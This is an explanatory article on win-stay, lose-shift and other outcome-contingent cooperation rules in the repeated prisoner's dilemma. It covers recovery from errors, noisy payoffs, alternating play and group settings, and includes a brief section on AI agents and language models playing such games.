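# Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and Other Outcome-Contingent Cooperation Rules in Repeated Interaction Between AI Agents

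## What is an outcome-contingent cooperation rule?

An outcome-contingent cooperation rule is a rule by which an agent that repeatedly meets the same partner decides whether to cooperate, based on its own payoff from their last encounter. If the payoff was good enough, the agent repeats its last move, and if not, it switches. The best-known rule of this kind is win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), also called Pavlov. An animal, a person or a computer program can follow it if it can act, register a payoff and remember one move. Researchers have mostly studied such rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

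### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose, at the same time and without consulting the other, whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects on a cooperator gets the highest payoff, T (for "temptation"). Mutual cooperation pays each player R ("reward"), mutual defection pays each P ("punishment"), and a player who cooperates with a defector gets S ("sucker"). The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T is above R, R above P and P above S. Take T=4, R=3, P=1 and S=0 as a running example. The payoffs to the player choosing the row are then:

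| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| **Defect** | 4 (T) | 1 (P) |

In a single round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting scores 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Two players who reason this way score 1 each, although they could have scored 3 each by cooperating. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play it a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the colleagues did not defect in every round.

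Repetition can encourage cooperation because a move now can affect how the other player behaves later. In theory, this fails if both players know exactly when the game ends, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Theorists therefore usually let the game continue after each round with a fixed probability δ, called the discount factor. The expected length is then 1/(1 − δ) rounds, as *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* explains, so δ = 0.9 gives an average of ten rounds. δ can also represent the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one.

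Suppose the other player follows grim trigger, cooperating until somebody defects and defecting ever after. Cooperating throughout yields 3/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start yields 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well once δ reaches 1/3, which corresponds to an average game length of one and a half rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash described grim trigger in his comments on Flood and Dresher's draft and pointed out that if both players follow it, neither can gain by switching to another strategy.

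A long game makes conditional cooperation possible, but not inevitable. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to change. When players do cooperate conditionally, what happens depends a good deal on the condition they use.

*Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) also requires that R exceed the average of T and S in the repeated game. Without this requirement, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. In the running example, taking turns gives each player an average payoff of 2 a round, so the requirement holds.

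### How an aspiration level produces a rule

An outcome-contingent rule has four parts: the action the agent took, the payoff it received, an aspiration level, and a decision to stay or shift. In the rule Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1998) describe in *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels*, the agent repeats its move if and only if the payoff was at least as high as the aspiration level. With two moves available, shifting means switching to the other move. With more than two, the rule also has to specify how the agent chooses its next move, and *Evolutionary games on graphs* mentions two options, picking a new strategy at random or imitating a neighbor.

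In the running example, an aspiration level of 2 makes 4 and 3 wins and 1 and 0 losses. An agent that cooperated with a cooperator got 3, so it cooperates again. If it cooperated with a defector, it got 0 and switches to defection. If it defected on a cooperator, it got 4 and keeps defecting. After mutual defection it has only 1, so it switches to cooperation. These four responses make up WSLS. Any aspiration level above 1 and up to and including 3 would produce the same behavior, because the same payoffs would count as wins.

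Outside that range the same scheme yields quite different rules.

| Aspiration level | Payoffs that count as wins | Resulting behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | T, R, P, S | Repeats the opening move forever |
| Above 0, up to 1 | T, R, P | Cooperates only after mutual cooperation |
| Above 1, up to 3 | T, R | WSLS |
| Above 3, up to 4 | T | Cooperates only after mutual defection |
| Above 4 | None | Alternates, whatever the other player does |

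An agent with a low aspiration level is unforgiving. If the level is 0.5, a payoff of 1 counts as a win. Once the agent defects, it can only get 1 or 4, which are both wins, so it never stops defecting. If it started by cooperating, its strategy is the same as grim trigger.

Very high standards also rule out steady cooperation. An agent that wants more than 3 treats the reward for mutual cooperation as a failure and defects, then cooperates again only after both sides have defected. Two such agents that start with the same move alternate between payoffs of 3 and 1, for an average of 2.

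*Evolutionary games on graphs* applies the name win-stay, lose-shift to the whole class of rules. In work on the prisoner's dilemma, the name usually means the version that counts T and R as wins, as it does below. The aspiration level can also change with experience, so one agent may move through several rows of the table during a game.

### WSLS beside other strategies

WSLS is a memory-one strategy, in which the player chooses each move based only on the last round. Such a strategy is described by an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. In the strategies below, these probabilities are all 0 or 1, but a more forgiving version of one of them might set some probabilities between 0 and 1.

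| Strategy | Opening move | After R (both cooperated) | After S (only the other defected) | After T (only the agent defected) | After P (both defected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organized around 1980, and WSLS is usually compared with it. The two strategies choose the same move after R and after S, but differ when the agent itself has defected. After exploiting a cooperator, a tit-for-tat player goes back to cooperating, while a WSLS player keeps defecting. After mutual defection, the tit-for-tat player keeps defecting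 and the WSLS player cooperates, which is how two WSLS players get back to cooperation after a mistake.

A tit-for-tat player reacts only to its partner's previous move. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* writes such "reactive" strategies as three numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round, after the partner cooperated, and after the partner defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0). WSLS cannot be written this way because its response to a partner's cooperation also depends on its own previous move.

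A WSLS player, however, does not need to observe the partner. In *Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations*, Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2010) study a setting in which each person's choice rewards or punishes somebody else but has no effect on the chooser's own payoff. In the strictest version, participants do not know that anybody else is involved. Tit-for-tat is impossible there because participants see no move to copy, but two people who strictly followed WSLS would still be rewarding each other by the third round.

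That success does not carry over to every group. Colman and colleagues also describe a ring in which each player's choice determines the next player's payoff. With three players, strict WSLS leads to joint cooperation only if all three open with the same move, a one-in-four chance if they choose at random. Posch and colleagues similarly conclude from analyzing games with two players and two moves that rules based only on one's own payoff are not enough in a wide range of social interactions.

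WSLS can also be stated as a rule under which an agent cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects if they made different moves. In a game without errors, this is equivalent to the payoff-based rule because an agent can infer the other player's move from which of the four payoffs it received. But comparing two moves requires different information from comparing a payoff with a standard, so agents using the two rules can behave differently when payoffs are unreliable.

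### Where the idea comes from

Colman and colleagues regard WSLS as essentially a formal version of the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed around 1900. The law holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response that brought satisfaction and less likely to repeat one that brought discomfort.

*Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) examines the same rule in a gambling problem, of a type now called a bandit problem. A player has two coins of unknown bias and earns a dollar for every head. Under the rule, the player keeps the same coin after heads and switches after tails. If the coins land heads with probabilities a and b, the long-run share of heads is (a + b − 2ab)/(2 − a − b). The player loses at most about 17.2 cents a toss in the long run compared with someone who always tosses the better coin. A player who picks a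 coin at random and never switches can lose an average of 50 cents a toss.

That is decent, but Robbins also gave a better rule. It relies on the average of all past results, with occasional compulsory tries of each coin, and its loss per toss shrinks to zero. So WSLS is a fairly crude way to learn about a fixed environment. But a partner in the prisoner's dilemma, unlike a coin, may respond to what the player does, and the case for WSLS in that game depends on that response.

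In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed in economics that people often take the first option that meets their aspiration level instead of searching for the best one. He called this satisficing. In *Win Stay—Lose Shift*, Posch (1997) built game players on this principle, including some that average their payoffs over several rounds before comparing them with their aspiration level.

Meanwhile, game researchers kept rediscovering the rule, as Colman and colleagues recount. John Thibaut and Harold Kelley suggested it in 1959 to explain how people learn to reward each other without knowing it. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah came across it in the prisoner's dilemma in 1965 and named it "Simpleton". David and Vivian Kraines found it again in 1989 and named it "Pavlov" because it works like a reflex.

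*Learning to cooperate with Pavlov* (Kraines and Kraines, 1993) describes Pavlov as a family of strategies that adapt by positive and negative conditioning. Each player adjusts its probability of cooperating after every round. A good payoff makes the move it just played more likely and a bad payoff makes it less likely, in steps of 1/n after R or P and 2/n after T or S. With n = 1, a single round is enough to switch the player completely between cooperating and defecting, and the strategy is WSLS. The Kraineses preferred slower learners, with n at 3 or 4. *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise* (Kraines and Kraines, 1995) reports later simulations in which the n = 1 version often did badly.

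The rule became famous through a different set of simulations, in which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund let populations of strategies mutate and compete. They reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) that WSLS, the simplest Pavlov rule, did unexpectedly well.

### Mistakes, misreadings and random payoffs

Nowak and Sigmund's players sometimes made the wrong move, and much of the later argument about WSLS concerns the effects of errors. It helps to distinguish between kinds of error.

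An execution error occurs when a player does the opposite of what its rule prescribes, such as defecting when it should have cooperated. If both players see the actual move, they still agree about what happened. The player who made the error may not realize it. The economist Robert Sugden considered players who do realize it and can atone by cooperating more afterwards.

A perception error occurs when a player misreads the other's move or its own payoff. The two players then have different records of the same round, and each responds to its own record. Players who always cooperate or always defect are unaffected because they ignore the past. A tit-for-tat player can go wrong by misreading the partner's move, but not by forgetting its own. A WSLS player can go wrong by misreading the partner's move or by forgetting its own.

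Payoffs can also be random, even when every player makes the intended move and reads the result correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Jonathan Bendor in which a player who cooperates with a defector gets S plus a random amount that averages zero. The players infer each other's moves from their payoffs, so a lucky draw can hide a defection.

Suppose an agent compares its payoff with an aspiration level of 2, and a random amount spread evenly between −2 and 2 is added to every payoff. After mutual cooperation, the agent gets less than 2 a quarter of the time and defects even though its partner cooperated. An agent that sees both moves and checks whether they match doesn't make this mistake. Without noise, any aspiration level between 1 and 3 leads to the same behavior, but with noise the exact level matters. Lowering it to 1.5 reduces the agent's chance of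 defecting by mistake after mutual cooperation to one eighth, but raises its chance of staying in mutual defection from one quarter to three eighths.

### Rules in AI agents

An AI agent can come to follow a rule like this in several ways. The simplest is for a programmer to write it in. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used opponents programmed this way to play against language models. Its thirteen fixed strategies for the cooperation games included tit-for-tat, grim trigger and the move-matching version of WSLS.

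An agent can also learn a rule by playing. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* studies how strategies develop under deep reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behavior in response to rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes work in which researchers trained lookup tables, small neural networks and other simple machines against a library of some 230 published strategies. Many of the trained players did well, but it is hard to work out what one would do at a given point in a game.

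A general-purpose language model may show a pattern that nobody trained it to have. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that models including Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 adjusted their cooperation to the partner's strategy without explicit training. The older GPT-4's behavior looks more like grim trigger than WSLS. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it switched permanently to defection after one bad encounter, even if the other player later cooperated.

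An observer has to infer a trained agent's rule from its play, and unbroken cooperation reveals almost nothing about which rule it follows. Players using WSLS, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperate all cooperate with one another in every round, and their behavior differs only after a defection. To tell WSLS from tit-for-tat, the observer needs to see what the agent does right after it defects.

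## How does win-stay, lose-shift recover from a mistaken move?

Suppose that two WSLS players are cooperating and that one of them, Alice, defects by accident in round 2 while her partner Bob cooperates as usual. In the running example, the game goes like this:

| Round | Alice | Bob | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 4 | 0 |
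| 3 | Defects (stays after a win) | Defects (shifts after a loss) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates (shifts after a loss) | Cooperates (shifts after a loss) | 3 | 3 |

Alice's mistake interrupts cooperation for two rounds. She gets 4 + 1 = 5 over those rounds instead of 6, so she loses 1. Bob, who made no mistake, gets 0 + 1 = 1 instead of 6, so he loses 5. Because Alice also loses, she has no reason to defect once on purpose and then go back to the rule. This requires T + P to be less than 2R, as it is here.

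If both players defect by mistake in the same round, they recover even more quickly. Each gets 1, counts it as a loss and cooperates in the next round.

Nowak and Sigmund named two important advantages of win-stay, lose-shift over tit-for-tat. It can correct occasional mistakes, and it exploits unconditional cooperators.

### How much cooperation survives

*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) models errors for all memory-one strategies by having every move flip with probability e, independently for each player and each round. It calculates the probability of moving from each of the four outcomes to each of the others, then finds the long-run frequencies that those probabilities leave unchanged. Because an error can lead from any outcome to any other, there is only one such set of frequencies, and the opening moves don't affect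 it.

For two WSLS players there is a shortcut. Both intend to cooperate if their last moves matched, and both intend to defect if their last moves differed. They therefore always have the same intention, and their moves differ only when exactly one of them makes an error. The probability of that is

q = 2e(1 − e).

A player cooperates either by intending to and succeeding, or by intending to defect and slipping. The overall probability is

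(1 − q)(1 − e) + qe.

With e = 0.01, q is 0.0198 and each player cooperates about 97.1% of the time. The average payoff is 2.94 a round, compared with 3 without errors. For small e, the cooperation rate is close to 1 − 3e because a single mistake results in three defections, the mistaken one and then one by each player. Cooperation falls to about 86% at e = 0.05 and 76% at e = 0.1.

### The same mistake in other pairs

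Tit-for-tat players handle the mistake much worse. In the next round, Bob copies Alice's defection while Alice copies Bob's cooperation. They swap roles every round after that, so each alternates between payoffs of 4 and 0, an average of 2.

Only another mistake can end this alternation. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates instead, mutual cooperation returns. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects, both players defect until one of them makes another mistake. These two mistakes are equally likely, and in the long run each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of rounds, so each player cooperates half the time.

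The 50% figure does not depend on how rare mistakes are, as long as they happen at all. Rarer mistakes only delay the decline. When two tit-for-tat players meet, each cooperates in round t with probability (1 + (1 − 2e)^t)/2. At e = 0.01, that is 91% in round 10, 68% in round 50 and 57% in round 100, so the flaw may hardly be noticeable in a ten-round game.

A pair using memory-one grim trigger does worse still. After one mistake, both players defect, and they keep defecting because each intends to cooperate only after a round in which both cooperated. Cooperation resumes only when both cooperate by mistake in the same round. With e = 0.01, this takes 10,000 rounds on average, and the restored cooperation lasts about 50 rounds before the next mistake. Both players cooperate in a fraction e/2 of rounds, or one in 200.

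Grim trigger and WSLS differ only in how they respond to mutual defection. As errors become rarer, the cooperation rate approaches 100% between two WSLS players and zero between two grim trigger players. Baek and colleagues therefore call WSLS a "self-cooperator" and grim trigger a "self-defector".

Suppose two players follow WSLS, except that after mutual defection each cooperates only with probability x. If x is 0.5, they take an average of six rounds to get from mutual defection back to mutual cooperation, even without further errors. If x is 0.1, they take an average of 118 rounds. Two players who follow WSLS exactly take one round. So an agent that has learned something close to WSLS, but only sometimes cooperates after mutual defection, may recover much more slowly than one that follows the rule exactly.

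The contrast between tit-for-tat and WSLS also appears in the classes of strategies they belong to. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) compares deterministic reactive strategies, such as tit-for-tat, with deterministic memory-one strategies, such as WSLS. For the reactive strategies, any error removed the advantage that repetition gives cooperation. The memory-one strategies kept the advantage while errors were rare, but lost it as errors became more frequent.

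### Why a shared loss repairs the mistake

Right after Alice defects by mistake, Alice has won and Bob has lost. Alice stays with defection and Bob shifts to it, so both now defect and receive the same losing payoff. Both then shift back to cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players instead swap moves each round after the mistake, so if their moves differ in one round, they also differ in the next.

This repair requires Bob to defect. If he kept cooperating while Alice followed WSLS, she would get 4 every round and keep defecting. Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated how often each outcome occurs when two players share any of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies. One of these strategies is the same as WSLS except that the victim of a defection keeps cooperating. When errors are rare, two players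 using it both cooperate in only half of all rounds, and in nearly all the others one player exploits the other.

When errors are rare, only three of the sixteen strategies lead to mutual cooperation in almost every round: WSLS, always cooperating, and cooperating unless both players defected in the previous round. Players using either of the other two recover faster than WSLS players, because both players cooperate again right after a one-sided mistake. But of the three, only WSLS has players retaliate against a deliberate defection.

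Kim and colleagues show that an observer needs many more than 1/e observations to tell these three strategies apart, where e is the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, 100 rounds would be far too few.

The repair also needs a partner who shifts at the right time. Suppose that Alice plays WSLS and Bob plays tit-for-tat. Both strategies sustain full cooperation when nobody makes mistakes. But if Alice defects by mistake, she stays with defection and Bob copies it, so both defect. Alice then shifts to cooperation while Bob copies her last defection. She gets 0 and shifts back to defection just as Bob copies her cooperation, and the three-round cycle starts again. Each player averages 5/3 a round until another mistake breaks the cycle.

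*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that when players take turns instead of moving at the same time, and sometimes make errors, a memory-one strategy can be stable and fully cooperative only if its response to mutual defection is partly random.

### What a second error does

The repair takes one round of mutual defection, but a second error can delay it. If one player cooperates by mistake in that round, the players' moves differ again, so both intend to defect in the next round and the repair takes one round longer. At e = 0.01, the probability of this delay is about 2%. If both players cooperate by mistake, cooperation resumes one round early.

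The payoffs depend heavily on who makes the second error. If Alice does, she gets 0 and Bob gets 4, which cancels the advantage from her first mistake. After the extra round of mutual defection, each has 5 points instead of the 9 they would have had without any mistakes. If Bob makes the second error, he gets 0 twice in a row. Alice then ends up with 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, the same as without mistakes, and Bob has 1.

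Second errors do not build up, however, because the players' moves match in about 98% of rounds, whatever they intend, and after any match both intend to cooperate in the next round. The 97.1% figure already includes these delays.

### Forgiveness and contrition

Adding forgiveness to tit-for-tat also lets players recover from mistakes. Generous tit-for-tat players always return cooperation but forgive a defection with probability g, so a single mistake leads to an average of 1/g defections, counting the mistake itself. With g = 1/3, the average is three, the same as for WSLS, and the long-run cooperation rate at e = 0.01 is also 97.1%. With g = 0.1, the cooperation rate is only about 92%.

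More forgiveness restores cooperation sooner but reduces the penalty for defecting. Baek and colleagues set the probability of forgiveness, g, at 1 − c/b, where c is what a player gives up by cooperating and b is what the partner gains. In the running example, c is 1 and b is 3, so g is 2/3. At this level, Alice loses nothing on average from her mistake, because the extra point she gains equals her expected loss from retaliation. Bob loses 3. If the players were any more forgiving, Alice would gain by defecting on purpose.

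Contrite tit-for-tat tracks who was at fault by giving each player a good or bad standing. A player who defects against a partner in good standing falls into bad standing, and returns to good standing by cooperating. Players using the strategy defect only if they are in good standing and their partner is not.

After her mistake, Alice cooperates and accepts one defection from Bob. His retaliation is justified, so it leaves his standing intact. Then both cooperate. Alice gets 4 + 0 and Bob gets 0 + 4, so each loses 2. This divides the loss much more fairly than WSLS does.

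Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund found in *The logic of contrition* (1997) that contrite tit-for-tat is much better than ordinary tit-for-tat at overcoming execution errors when both players use it, and just as good at invading a population of defectors. But it is vulnerable to errors in perception, because players who misread a move can disagree about who is in good standing.

The table compares the strategies when both players use the same one. The losses result from a single mistake with no further errors, and the cooperation rates assume e = 0.01.

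| Strategy | Loss to the player who erred | Loss to the victim | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 1 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 1.8 on average | 4.2 on average | 97.1% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 2/3 | 0 on average | 3 on average | 98.5% |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 | 98.0% |
| Tit-for-tat | About 1 a round, indefinitely | About 1 a round, indefinitely | 50% |
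| Memory-one grim trigger | About 2 a round, indefinitely | About 2 a round, indefinitely | 1.5% |

By these figures, WSLS is a good way to repair mistakes, but not the best. Its advantage is simplicity, since a WSLS player needs neither a random device nor a record of standing.

In *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) looked for a deterministic strategy that would restore cooperation after a mistake when both players use it, exploit unconditional cooperators, and prevent any opponent from repeatedly exploiting its user. No memory-one strategy met all three conditions, and WSLS fails the third because an unconditional defector can exploit it. Of the 65,536 deterministic strategies that use the last two rounds, four met all three, and they chose the one that also recovers when both players err at once.

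Under this strategy, Alice normally plays tit-for-tat. After a mistake of her own, she does the opposite of Bob's last move until cooperation returns, or until he defects twice in a row while she cooperates. She first defects again, as a WSLS player would, and Bob defects in the same round. Then she cooperates while Bob retaliates once more, and after that both cooperate. Each gets 5 over the three disrupted rounds instead of 9. This repair is slower than the WSLS repair and reduces the pair's total payoff more, but both players lose the same amount and Bob can't trigger the repair sequence at will.

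### How the remedies did in noisy tournaments

All these calculations pair a strategy with itself. In a tournament, players also meet partners who respond to mistakes in other ways.

*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reran the surviving code of the 63 entries. Without noise, tit-for-tat won 63% of 25,000 repetitions. When each move had a 1% chance of flipping, it dropped from first place to 28th, and average cooperation across the tournament fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner had originally come 47th. An entry similar to tit-for-tat, but with ways to escape mutual defection and alternating retaliation, stayed in the top ten.

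Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is a little unfair, because many entrants would probably have added some error correction if they had expected noise. The effect of noise also depends on which strategies are competing. Among 272 strategies, tit-for-tat started much lower and fell much less, from 57th without noise to 70th with 1% noise.

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod tested three remedies for noise. They added generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat and Pavlov to the strategies from Axelrod's second tournament, with random errors in carrying out moves. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Wu and Axelrod also ran an ecological simulation, in which successful strategies spread and poor ones died out. Once the other players had adapted to noise, contrite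 tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

They concluded that Pavlov was not robust. That is compatible with its 97% cooperation rate in self-play, since few of its opponents in Axelrod's field would have shifted back to cooperation when it did. According to Knight and colleagues, many of the entrants had designed their strategies to resemble tit-for-tat or to cooperate well with it. Pavlov and tit-for-tat can't recover from a mistake when they play each other.

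## Which other kinds of noise does the rule survive?

Alice and Bob could easily repair her mistaken defection because they both saw it, moved at the same time, received exact payoffs and had no other partners. If any of these conditions changes, the repair may take longer or fail.

### Misreading a move

Suppose both players cooperate in round 2, but Alice misreads Bob's move as a defection. The table shows what happens next when both play WSLS and when both play contrite tit-for-tat (C for cooperate, D for defect).

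| Round | WSLS: Alice | WSLS: Bob | Contrite: Alice | Contrite: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Alice misreads Bob) | C | C | C | C |
| 3 | D | C | D | C |
| 4 | D | D | C | D |
| 5 | C | C | D | C |
| 6 | C | C | C | D |

The WSLS players recover. Alice thinks she cooperated with a defector, so she shifts to defection in round 3, while Bob keeps cooperating. Both see round 3 correctly, and the game then continues as if Alice had defected by mistake. She loses 1 and Bob loses 5, the same as after an execution error.

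For a WSLS player that compares moves, misreading one of the two moves always reverses its next choice. Misreading 1% of rounds therefore has the same long-run effect as making the wrong move in 1% of rounds, and in either case two such players cooperate 97.1% of the time. If they make both kinds of error, each at a rate of 1%, they cooperate about 94.3% of the time. A WSLS player that looks only at its payoff is a little safer, because 3 and 4 are both wins and mistaking a 3 for a 4 doesn't change its next move.

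The contrite players don't recover. As Boerlijst and colleagues show, Alice regards her defection in round 3 as justified retaliation, but Bob regards it as unprovoked and retaliates in round 4. Alice thinks his defection is unprovoked, so she retaliates in turn. They continue this way, averaging 2 a round, until another error interrupts them. WSLS players keep no record of blame, so they need only one correctly observed round to agree again about what happened.

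All this assumes that misreadings are occasional and independent, which they need not be if somebody falsifies the outcomes on purpose.

### Payoffs that fluctuate

Random payoffs can make mutual cooperation look like a loss to an agent that sees only its own payoff. Let A be the aspiration level, and suppose that each payoff varies around its mean according to a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability of a false loss after mutual cooperation is then

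Φ(−(R − A)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. What matters is the gap between R and the aspiration level, measured in standard deviations. With R = 3, A = 2 and σ = 0.5, the gap is two standard deviations and the probability is about 2.3%.

Mutual defection can also look like a win, with probability Φ(−(A − P)/σ). With an aspiration level of 2, this equals the probability of a false loss. The table includes both errors and the rarer misjudgments after T and S, assuming independent draws for the two players.

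| Standard deviation of payoffs | Probability of a false loss | Long-run cooperation between two WSLS players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 94% |
| 1 | 16% | 66% |
| 2 | 31% | 50% |

When σ is 0.5 or less, the repair is reliable. After a false loss, Alice defects on a cooperator, so she gets about 4 and Bob gets about 0. Both payoffs are far enough from 2 that the players are very unlikely to misjudge them. Larger fluctuations are a problem because false losses come so often that the players are constantly repairing cooperation.

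One remedy is to lower the aspiration level. With σ = 0.5, lowering it from 2 to 1.5 raises long-run cooperation from 94% to 99.4%. Both players become less likely to return to cooperation immediately after mutual defection (71%, down from 96%), but they spend nearly all their time in mutual cooperation, so avoiding false losses there matters more.

Another remedy is to average several payoffs before deciding, as some of Posch's players do. Suppose σ is 1 and both players keep the same move for four rounds, then compare their average payoff with 2. Averaging over four rounds halves the standard deviation, so cooperation rises from 66% to 94%. However, a false loss now disrupts eight rounds instead of two, because one player exploits the other for four rounds and then both defect for four. The calculation assumes that both players decide in the same rounds. If they don't, one player's average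 can mix payoffs from before and after the other's switch.

Posch used computer simulations to study how many rounds a player should observe, which aspiration level works well and how noise affects players. Some simulations assigned players a randomly selected game instead of the prisoner's dilemma. WSLS strategies were very successful under that uncertainty, which suggests that their usefulness doesn't depend on knowing the payoffs in advance.

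### Taking turns

WSLS players repair mistakes by returning to cooperation at the same moment. If they take turns to move, they can't.

Turn-taking is easier to analyze when each move has its own effect on the two players' payoffs. *Simple Adaptive Strategy Wins the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hauert and Stenull, 2002) treats the payoffs of the running example as equivalent to a game in which a cooperator loses 1 and the partner gains 3. Suppose Alice and Bob play this game in turns, each responding to both players' latest moves, and Alice defects by mistake on turn 1.

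| Turn | Player | Own last move | Partner's last move | New move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | C | C | D (by mistake) |
| 2 | Bob | C | D | D |
| 3 | Alice | D | D | C |
| 4 | Bob | D | C | D |
| 5 | Alice | C | D | D |
| 6 | Bob | D | D | C |
| 7 | Alice | D | C | D |

On turn 3, Alice responds to mutual defection by cooperating. If Bob moved at the same time, he would cooperate too. Instead he moves after her and sees that he defected and she cooperated. That is a win, so he defects again. The pattern of two defections and one cooperation then repeats indefinitely.

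An error during mutual cooperation always starts the three-turn cycle, but another error can restore cooperation only if it comes at one particular point in the cycle. The players therefore spend three quarters of their time in the cycle, where they cooperate on a third of turns. Their overall cooperation rate is 50% however rare errors are, the same as for tit-for-tat players who move simultaneously.

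The repair fails because Bob keeps exploiting Alice on turn 4. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* describes a strategy without this flaw, called stochastic firm-but-fair. It always answers cooperation with cooperation, defects after being exploited, and randomizes after mutual defection. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and a 1% error rate, it cooperates after mutual defection about 66% of the time. If Alice and Bob both used it, Bob would still defect on turn 2, but as soon as one of them cooperated again, the other would too.

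Sigmund and Nowak (1994), in *The alternating prisoner's dilemma*, found that evolution in alternating games tends toward generous tit-for-tat, and that WSLS strategies succeed there only if they remember more of the past. Later simulations in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* found almost identical cooperation rates in simultaneous and alternating play when players made no errors. At a 2% error rate, players who moved simultaneously cooperated more, especially when the benefit of cooperation was moderate. Choosing the next player at random did not help WSLS either. Players still sustained cooperation under random order with strategies like generous tit-for-tat and stochastic firm-but-fair, though mutual cooperation evolved most readily under strict alternation.

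### Groups and the all-or-none rule

Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, studied groups in which each member can contribute to a common pool. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor F and divides the total equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. In simulations with groups of two to ten and a 5% error rate, the prevailing strategies resembled a rule they call all-or-none, in which a player cooperates if everyone made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. With two players, this rule is the same as win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS).

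In a group of any size, if one member defects by mistake, everyone defects in the next round. Because that round is unanimous, everyone cooperates in the round after it.

Larger groups make more mistakes, though. As in a pair, all members always intend the same move, so a round is unanimous if nobody makes an error. (It is also unanimous if everybody does, but that is very unlikely except in tiny groups.) In a group of N players with error rate e, the probability of an error-free round is (1 − e)^N. The resulting cooperation rates are:

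| Group size | Cooperation with 1% errors | Cooperation with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 86% |
| 5 | 94% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 59% |
| 50 | 60% | 12% |
| 100 | 37% | 6% |

Repair also takes longer in a big group. When everyone intends to defect, one member who cooperates by accident breaks the unanimity, and the group defects for another round. At a 5% error rate, a group of 10 waits an average of 1.7 rounds for a unanimous round, while a group of 100 waits about 169.

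The obvious fix is to tolerate a few exceptions. Pinheiro and colleagues found that in groups of five, players evolved to treat near-unanimity as unanimity when the error rate rose above about 10%. In a group of 10 with 5% errors, ignoring a single exception would raise cooperation from 59% to 87%, but it would also let one member defect in every round without the others ever responding.

All-or-none also requires more information than WSLS does in a pair. Suppose a group of five has F = 4.25, one of the settings in Pinheiro and colleagues' simulations, and each contribution costs 1. If everyone cooperates, each member gets 3.25. If only one member defects, the defector gets 3.4 and the cooperators get 2.4. If only one member cooperates, each defector gets 0.85. Under all-or-none, a player changes its move after getting 2.4 but keeps it after getting 0.85, and no aspiration level can produce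 that behavior.

Players who judge by their own payoffs can still recover from some mistakes. With an aspiration level of 3, they recover from a single defection just as all-or-none players do. But if two of the five defect at once, the defectors get 2.55 and the cooperators get 1.55, so all five count the round as a loss and switch. Now two cooperate and three defect, all five lose again, and the two groups keep swapping moves until someone makes another error. An aspiration level of 2.5 avoids this, but the safe range is narrow. At 2.4 or below, the cooperators keep cooperating with a lone defector, and above 2.55 the swapping returns.

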